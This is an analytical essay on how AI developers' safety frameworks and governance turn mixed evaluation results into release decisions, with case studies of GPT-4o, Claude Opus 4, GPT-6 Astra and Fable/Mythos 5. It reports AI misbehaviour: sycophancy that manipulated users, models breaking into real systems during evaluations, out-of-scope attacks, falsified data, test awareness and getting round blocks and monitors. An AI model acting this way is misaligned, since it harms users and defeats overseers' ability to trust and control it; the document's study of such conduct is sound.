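A promise restrains a company only if people can tell when it applies and the company must then act. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy is weaker on both counts. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a strong argument, and it describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says third parties should ideally judge the arguments.

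*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything to compensate. GovAI values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

One Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but argued that the old policy was never as binding as it seemed. Anthropic could always revise it, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI also thinks, on balance, that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

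The employee's reply is accurate, but it is also a reason to trust the new policy less, because Anthropic can revise that policy just as easily. The old policy had the advantage of firm rules, which a company can escape only by changing them in public, where critics can object. A company can apply a flexible standard more loosely without revising the text.

Outside reviewers can make that harder if they see the evidence. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report and a lot of other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could agree about the risk and disagree about the threshold because Anthropic reports the two separately. If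 Anthropic had published only "safe to deploy", the disagreement might never have become public.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of only some reports, those that cover models past the automated research threshold and leave out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review.

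### When rivals' models count

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both let the company consider marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already create. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This clause is narrower than Fortune's account, which reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one.

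Anthropic treats its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from the whole industry, as part of its argument for going ahead. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high but relies partly on its own contribution being small, it must describe its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The decision also needs more senior approval. Anthropic promises to say so when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

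To see why that promise matters, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% if all the leading models have strong safeguards, and 5% if at least one does not, because attackers will use that one. The first developer to weaken its safeguards adds four percentage points. After that, every other developer can weaken its own and truthfully say that it added no risk. None of them can then lower the risk alone, but together they could return it to 1% by restoring their safeguards.

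Anthropic gives roughly this problem as its reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Some of its promises depend on what its rivals do. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them.

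Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so. It also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) relies on critical capability levels, which describe abilities that could create a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. The levels cover misuse, such as cyberattacks, and automated AI research. The company runs early-warning tests and sets their alert thresholds low enough to give it time to respond before a model reaches a critical level.

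After an alert, Google DeepMind makes a holistic assessment of the model's abilities and whether the risk is acceptable, rather than an automatic finding. If a model has reached a critical level, the company prepares a safety case for its safeguards and releases the model only after an internal review finds the case adequate. The fixed rule therefore gives way to judgment at about the same point as in OpenAI's framework. The safety case should make the reasoning easier to check, but "adequate" is as open to interpretation as "sufficiently minimize".

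xAI left much less to judgement in the risk management framework it published in August 2025. It said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure.

Anyone with the results can check whether a model meets xAI's limits, but not whether it meets a standard like "sufficiently minimize". However, a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, even though most careful reviewers would want to examine it further. A low answer rate on a set list of questions is also weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

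### The European acceptance step

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers decide whether risks are acceptable in a separate step, after analysing them and before deciding whether to go ahead. For each systemic risk, a provider normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, and assess the risks again.

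The provider must also write down why it accepts the risks and what foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. For example, if the justification depends on attackers lacking a particular tool, the provider knows to reconsider when someone publishes that tool.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to comply with the code and a California law. It accompanies the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" of its approach. For biological and other weapons, Tier 1 covers models that are little better than a search engine or give experts minor help. Tier 2 models can help novices create known threats. Tier 3 models can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human help. Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework.

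Cyber offence and loss of control also have three tiers each, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand, so this risk is unlikely to stop a release.

OpenAI considers a risk's tier together with the safeguards and the likelihood and size of the harm, and does not name a tier at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It does not set a fixed size for the safety margin either. OpenAI says that, as a precaution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. Anthropic has done the same in its zone of ambiguity.

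OpenAI's two frameworks also define severe harm differently. The Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would count under the first but not the second. OpenAI could therefore correctly find that a model poses little risk of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework and still have more work to do under the Frontier Governance Framework.

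Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the code calls for a judgement on overall risk, but providers have to work out for themselves how to reach it from the separate risks. The table shows what each framework specifies in advance and what it leaves open.

| Framework | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Four levels per category, and no release above medium | The rating in each category |
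| OpenAI, version 2 | Tracked categories, descriptions of High and Critical, and indicative test scores | Whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers for three of four risks, and a written justification | How much remaining risk is acceptable, and the size of the margin |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Thresholds, and the standard of safeguards that each requires | Whether a model is far enough from a threshold |
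| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Threats to assess, the three judgements to make, and regular reports | Whether an argument is strong, how high the overall risk is, and whether benefits justify it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical capability levels, alert thresholds, and a safety case at those levels | Whether a model has reached a level, and whether the safety case is adequate |
| xAI, August 2025 | Maximum rates of restricted answers and dishonesty | Which tests and limits to use |
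| EU code of practice | The steps, a safety margin, and a written justification | The tiers, the size of the margin, and what is acceptable |

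## How were mixed safety results combined in actual releases?

Written frameworks leave much of the final release decision to judgement, so the best evidence of how companies make it is what they released. Enough is public about four releases from 2025 and 2026 to trace each one from the separate evaluation results to the decision and what followed. Most of the facts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had reasons to present their choices favourably.

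### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of skills and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Users in a small trial of the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly raise sycophancy.

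OpenAI therefore had good numbers but doubts from a few people, and it launched because of the users' response. This was late aggregation, since the decision-makers knew about the doubts and gave them less weight. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company later called the launch the wrong decision.

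OpenAI's account also suggests why the numbers were misleading, though this is an inference. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial measured the same kind of ratings, along with preferences and usage. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. If that happened here, the trial was weak evidence, and the testers' impressions were stronger evidence than they seemed because they came from a different method.

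The training also had an aggregation problem. OpenAI rewards a model on several signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity, and their relative weights shape how it behaves. Each change in this update had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal has 60 of 100 points of weight, and the company adds a signal for user approval worth 25 points. The main signal's share falls from 60% to 48%, even though nobody decided to reduce it.

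A weighted average would probably have favoured release too, because the testers' doubts had no score and OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy. Giving the testers a veto would have stopped the update, but it might also stop many harmless ones. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have doubts about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. An update that testers doubt then has about a 23% chance of being bad, up from 10%. That is too low to reject the update, but it easily justifies another week of testing when hundreds of millions of people will use the model.

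OpenAI now treats problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, and it committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early trial with volunteers for some updates. The final decision is still a judgement, and OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's doubt has to be to stop a launch.

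### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

A month later, Anthropic had a rule that required it to apply its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to a model unless it had shown that the model was far enough below a capability threshold. The threshold concerned help for people with basic scientific training who wanted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The evidence suggested that Claude Opus 4 might have reached the threshold but did not establish that it had. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Opus 4 was also better at using tools and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red-teamers, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved as well,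 but Anthropic judged that it did not come near the threshold.

None of this established how much the model would help a real novice. Anthropic said it was still working out whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but released the model with them anyway. People still had to judge that the evidence was too worrying to place Opus 4 clearly below the threshold, but after that the rule determined the decision. Unresolved doubts led to extra protection for Opus 4, whereas GPT-4o's launch had gone ahead as planned despite such doubts.

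Anthropic had also prepared for this result. Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on the biological tasks, so after its release Anthropic decided to put the stricter safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary. The safeguards included real-time filters, which at first covered only biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy a file as large as a model. Preparing the safeguards before launch presumably made the cautious choice much easier, because Anthropic did not have to delay a finished model to build them.

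A simple calculation shows why Anthropic did not need to settle whether the model was dangerous before applying safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cause a loss of 1, through blocked legitimate requests and extra computing, and would prevent a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. They are then worth applying if the chance of danger is above 1%. Both 5% and 50% are above that threshold, so there is little reason to wait for more tests to distinguish between them. If the safeguards caused a loss of 30, the threshold would be 30%, and the decision would depend on whether the chance was 5% or 50%.

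Anthropic kept evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The absence of a disaster can't show whether Opus 4 needed them, because a disaster would be unlikely with either a harmless model or a dangerous one with good safeguards.

Critics objected to a different part of the decision. Anthropic had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and said it had. But it had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy in force at the release did not publicly define it. The objection is a good one because, although outsiders could see that Anthropic had been cautious about ASL-3, they had much less to go on in judging its claim that the model did not need ASL-4.

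### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

Astra was a harder case, because OpenAI's own framework seemed to call for a halt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. On 1 September, OpenAI found that Astra met this standard, and it released the model two days later.

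One of the automated tests, ExploitBench, had stopped being useful. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The score uses the best results from five attempts at each flaw, so a model that fully succeeded on only 60% of attempts would still score about 99%. Astra may also have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published one and used that.

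OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On these, Astra took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The expert tests were closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise for safety and check the results but were not allowed to give the model ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

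An outside security company, Irregular, got a partly different result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Different test conditions may explain the difference, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. Even so, OpenAI had to extrapolate from a few impressive successes, involving one browser and one operating system, to "many" critical systems. It chose the more cautious reading.

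The biological finding depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. OpenAI compared Astra with preset thresholds on four tests of laboratory skill. It counted refusals as correct answers because training a model to refuse can hide what it is able to do. This raised Astra's score on one test from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. Astra therefore passed three of the four thresholds instead of two, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

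The results on safeguards and behaviour were mostly encouraging.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prompts designed to extract cyber help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get round a blocked action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
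| Showed awareness of being tested in simulated coding | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The refusal comparison makes Astra look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI's attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. An 8.5% failure rate is also high for the model alone. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten prompts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. However, OpenAI also uses filters and account checks, and four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

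Outside testing gave reasons for caution about the alignment gains. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in two of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it is unclear what it would do in a real one. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be being tested so often that Apollo did not regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

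OpenAI also reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models, but wrote that the model's alignment results made the company confident in releasing it.

That reasoning is compensatory, and it is open to the same doubt as Model A's score of 90 for misaligned action, because weak monitoring makes good test results harder to trust. OpenAI checked part of this concern by looking at simulated coding tasks in which neither model voiced any awareness of a test. On those tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, although the check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

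OpenAI followed its framework's procedure for combining the results, and its leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The public can read a summary of the Safeguards Report, but not an account of how the Safety Advisory Group weighed the results against each other.

OpenAI addressed some of the risk by restricting who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It limited them to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With that access, Astra completes 92% of tasks that involve proving a flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% without it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

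### Did OpenAI follow its rule on Critical models?

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused training on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and stopped any work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. But some training and testing of Astra continued throughout.

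OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" so that monitoring, alignment and security could catch up, and that work could resume once it met the stricter requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. None of its three announcements before the release mentions the instruction to halt.

OpenAI can be defended on the wording of the rule. In August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and it had new controls in place by the time it made the finding. The rule also required OpenAI to specify a standard but did not say it had to publish one.

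The case against OpenAI is about the order of events, because outsiders never saw a Critical standard that OpenAI had set before it judged whether Astra met it. The framework called for extra safeguards even on models that OpenAI only forecast would become Critical, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before it had such a model. When version 2 came out, AI Lab Watch noted that it didn't specify a response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It then announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough.

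This does not show that the safeguards were inadequate. The pauses were costly and might not have happened without a written threshold. But a company that writes a standard while assessing a finished model can, even unintentionally, write one that the model will pass.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added caveats to the system card. Among other things, it clarified that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings. Readers who had seen only the first version could easily have concluded from those results that it would be.

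### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic considers whether a model's benefits justify its risks. One example is the June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public got the restricted Fable 5, while a small vetted group got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions.

The main conflict was that the model's skill at finding security flaws, which defenders want, also makes it dangerous if attackers get access to it. The evidence on the model's own behaviour was also mixed. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but there were signs that the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

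Anthropic did not publish a calculation, but a hypothetical one shows why different terms can make sense. Suppose good use of the full model produces 10 units of benefit, good use of the restricted model produces 8, and misuse of either does 100 units of harm.

| Release | Chance of misuse | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full model to the public | 15% | −6.5 |
| Restricted model to the public | 1% | 6.9 |
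| Full model to vetted defenders | 1% | 8.9 |
| Restricted model to vetted defenders | 0.1% | 7.9 |

The best choice is to give the public the restricted model and defenders the full model. A single risk rating for the model could not lead to that choice, because the risk depends on who is using it. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, called the public release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

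The benefits of a release are harder to check than its risks. In a policy passage quoted by Axios, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe. On that view, keeping up with rivals is a benefit, and it grows as the rivals become more careless. The argument may be right, but it also suits a company that wants to release its model, and it could support almost any release.

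After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, Axios reported. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to low in August but kept the split between public and vetted access. A rule that allowed only very low risk would have forced it to withdraw the models or strengthen the safeguards until the rating fell. Anthropic's policy has no such limit, so it could accept the higher rating if it still thought the benefits justified the risk.

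### How much can four releases show?

All four decisions mixed fixed rules with judgement, in different places.

| Release | Fixed beforehand | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Safety tests that could block a launch | Whether testers' doubts outweighed users' approval |
| Claude Opus 4 | Stricter safeguards unless the model was clearly below the threshold | Whether it was clearly below |
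| GPT-6 Astra | A description of Critical, and an instruction to halt | Whether Astra was Critical, and which safeguards were enough |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The threats to assess, and a duty to weigh benefits | Whether the benefits justified the risks, and for whom |

These cases can show what is possible. GPT-4o clearly shows that combining results late can fail even when decision-makers have the crucial warning. Opus 4 shows that a company can act on a preset rule before settling what its test results mean. With Astra, a written threshold led to delays, but decision-makers used judgement instead where the rule was strictest.

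These releases can't show which way of combining evidence works better on average, because the companies, risks and stakes also differed. The GPT-4o update might have gone wrong under any method, because no launch test measured the behaviour that mattered.

Only the GPT-4o release has a clear outcome, because its problem was common and visible and reached millions of people within days. The dangers that worried OpenAI and Anthropic in the other three cases are rare, so a period without incident is very weak evidence of how likely they are. If Astra had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of three months without one would be about 99.7%. If the yearly chance were 10%, it would still be about 97%, so three months without a catastrophe, from September to December, would barely help distinguish the two risks.

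The four cases are also a skewed sample. All four models reached customers, so none shows a company weighing mixed results and permanently withholding a model. Releases in which the conflict never became public are missing too. OpenAI wrote its account of GPT-4o after an embarrassing failure, which may be why it is so frank about what the testers had said. No comparable record exists of updates that testers disliked but that turned out well, and one would be needed to judge how far to trust testers next time.

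Routine updates could supply better evidence. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and problems with such updates can show up within days. If a company recorded a fixed formula's recommendation, its testers' views and its own decision before each update, it could eventually compare all three with what happened after release.

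## Who should make the final decision?

The company that built a model usually makes the final decision on whether to release it, although many of the people a mistake would harm have no say. That decision combines four tasks, and whether someone else should make it depends on which task is in dispute.

| Task | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Producing results | How often do attackers get past the filter? | Technical skill, and freedom to report bad news |
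| Setting weights or thresholds | How many successful attacks in 100 are too many? | A right to choose between competing values |
| Judging residual risk | How likely is severe harm with these safeguards and these users? | Knowledge of several fields, and distance from the launch |
| Accepting the risk for others | Should outsiders bear that risk in return for the model's benefits? | Authority to act for them, and accountability afterwards |

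If one manager runs the filter test, chooses the pass mark, declares the remaining risk low and approves the launch, they could loosen the standard at any step without anyone noticing. In medicine, by contrast, a surgeon estimates the chance that an operation will go wrong, but the patient decides whether to accept that risk. No developer can ask everyone a cyberattack might harm, so somebody has to accept the risk on their behalf, and knowing the most about it does not give a person the right to do so.

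### Can evaluators leave values to others?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid questions of value by reporting only facts, which suggests that evaluators can't either. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so anyone who accepts a claim has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

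By this argument, an evaluator who writes "the model lacks this capability" has already decided how much doubt to ignore. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject claims, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

Suppose an evaluator estimates a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for releasing a safe model and −100 for releasing a dangerous one, a leader would release the model because the chance of danger is below the cut-off of about 9%. A more cautious leader who puts the harm at 1,000 instead of 100 has a cut-off of about 1% and would withhold it. Both leaders can use the 5% estimate. If the evaluator had written only "safe", the more cautious leader would have adopted the evaluator's values without knowing it.

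Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports 5% has accepted that 5% is the right figure, which is one more claim that could be wrong. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), added that scientists make such choices long before they calculate a probability. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Dioxin looks more dangerous if the borderline slides are counted as tumours.

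People who grade AI tests face the same choice. Suppose a model clearly does something dangerous in 4 of 100 transcripts and arguably does so in 6 more. A grader who has to mark each transcript pass or fail could report any failure rate from 4% to 10%. If the grader instead reports 4 clear failures and 6 doubtful ones, leaders can see how much depends on the doubtful cases. Evaluators can't report all of the thousands of small judgements they make, but they can report the few that might change the decision. Jeffrey's reply therefore works better as advice on reporting than as proof that evaluation can be free of values.

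Douglas also limits the role of values. The harm a mistake would do is a good reason to ask for more evidence before calling a model safe, but the revenue from a launch is not evidence that the model is safe.

### Who has the authority now?

Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework describes how OpenAI decides. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then accepts the risk and makes the go/no-go decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

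OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the committee's leaders when the board formed it (OpenAI, 2024), so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. Later that year, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter and without Altman. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders brief the committee on test results, but it also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, so it has some chance of hearing about a problem that leaders play down.

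At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's policy. They judge whether a Risk Report is adequate, decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from it, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This check is sensible, because "others are doing it anyway" can justify almost any release. But the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people whose decision the board would check. The officer can therefore influence whether marginal risk is judged to have played a major role, and so whether the board gets a vote.

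Anthropic's staff provide another check, because the company promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were good.

Google publishes less about who decides than it used to. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gave three examples of bodies that could approve the response when a model set off an early warning: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Google DeepMind (2025) said the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analysed risks and recommended safety measures. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "appropriate governance function"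 decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalation, but names no committee or executive.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Its reviewers also criticised Meta for giving its board no specified power over deployment and xAI for having no defined decision-maker. Outsiders can't hold anyone to account for a decision if they don't know who made it, even if Google's councils are doing careful work.

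### Should leaders be able to overrule safety staff?

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, because leaders are under more pressure to launch than the people who assess the risk. But this change alone would not make the group independent. Leaders who disliked its decisions could appoint more agreeable members within a year, so the board would also have to take over the appointments.

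Leaders also sometimes need to act without waiting for a committee, for example to withdraw a model that is causing harm. OpenAI could still let the chief executive stop any release alone, but require the board's approval for the more dangerous decision to release a model against the group's advice. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs already let any one of several senior leaders veto a run.

A second approval helps only if the second approver can notice what the first one missed. Suppose leadership wrongly approves 30% of dangerous models. If the board is equally fallible but makes its mistakes independently, both would approve only 9% of them. If the board sees only leadership's summary, it may make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay at 30%.

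It also matters who prepares the evidence. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Nobody disputed that senior staff in different teams were now responsible for different subjects.

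Constantin concluded that no single team had the whole picture any more, but by OpenAI's account, Jain would have it. Dividing the work by subject makes it easier to miss risks that span several, such as strong cyber ability in a model that is hard to monitor. OpenAI had to judge that combination in Astra about a month after the reported change.

### How managers reversed the advice on Challenger

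On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the boosters. They wanted to wait until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature on the coldest earlier launch.

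NASA's managers objected, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private break, during which a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, but only the four managers voted, and they reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

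Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but the night before this launch they had to prove that it was not. That change can determine the decision even if nobody's estimate of the risk changes. Suppose proof requires 95% confidence, and the engineers think there is a 30% chance that the seals will fail. They are only 70% sure that the launch is safe and 30% sure that it is unsafe, so they can't prove either. The launch would be stopped under the normal rule but would go ahead under the one applied that night.

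The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which included a warm one, so the link with temperature looked weak. The commission later included the flights with undamaged seals. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. A manager who had asked for the full record instead of proof might have seen the pattern that night. The most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch, who had the formal authority to stop it, never heard about the dispute.

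In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that over several years both they and the engineers had come to accept damaged seals as normal. She disputes the popular view that the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If Vaughan is right, a veto for the engineers would probably have saved Challenger but might not have led NASA to fix the seals earlier, because the engineers had agreed to the previous flights.

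OpenAI's framework puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model, since the Safety Advisory Group has to be confident in the safeguards before it recommends deployment. A chief executive who overruled the group because it had not proved the model dangerous would shift that burden onto the group, as NASA and Thiokol did with their engineers. A developer can make such a shift harder by requiring that objections reach the final decision-maker in the objectors' own words.

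### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Access to information | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Deep, often in one field | Limited, since the developer pays them | Best for test results | Little to the public | Fast |
| Executives | Broad | Weak, since they gain from a launch | Good, but mostly through summaries | To the board, investors and courts | Fast |
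| Board | Varies | Better if no executives sit on it | Mostly briefings | Depends on its legal duties | Medium |
| Outside auditors | Potentially deep | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Depends on the contract | Mostly through reputation | Medium |
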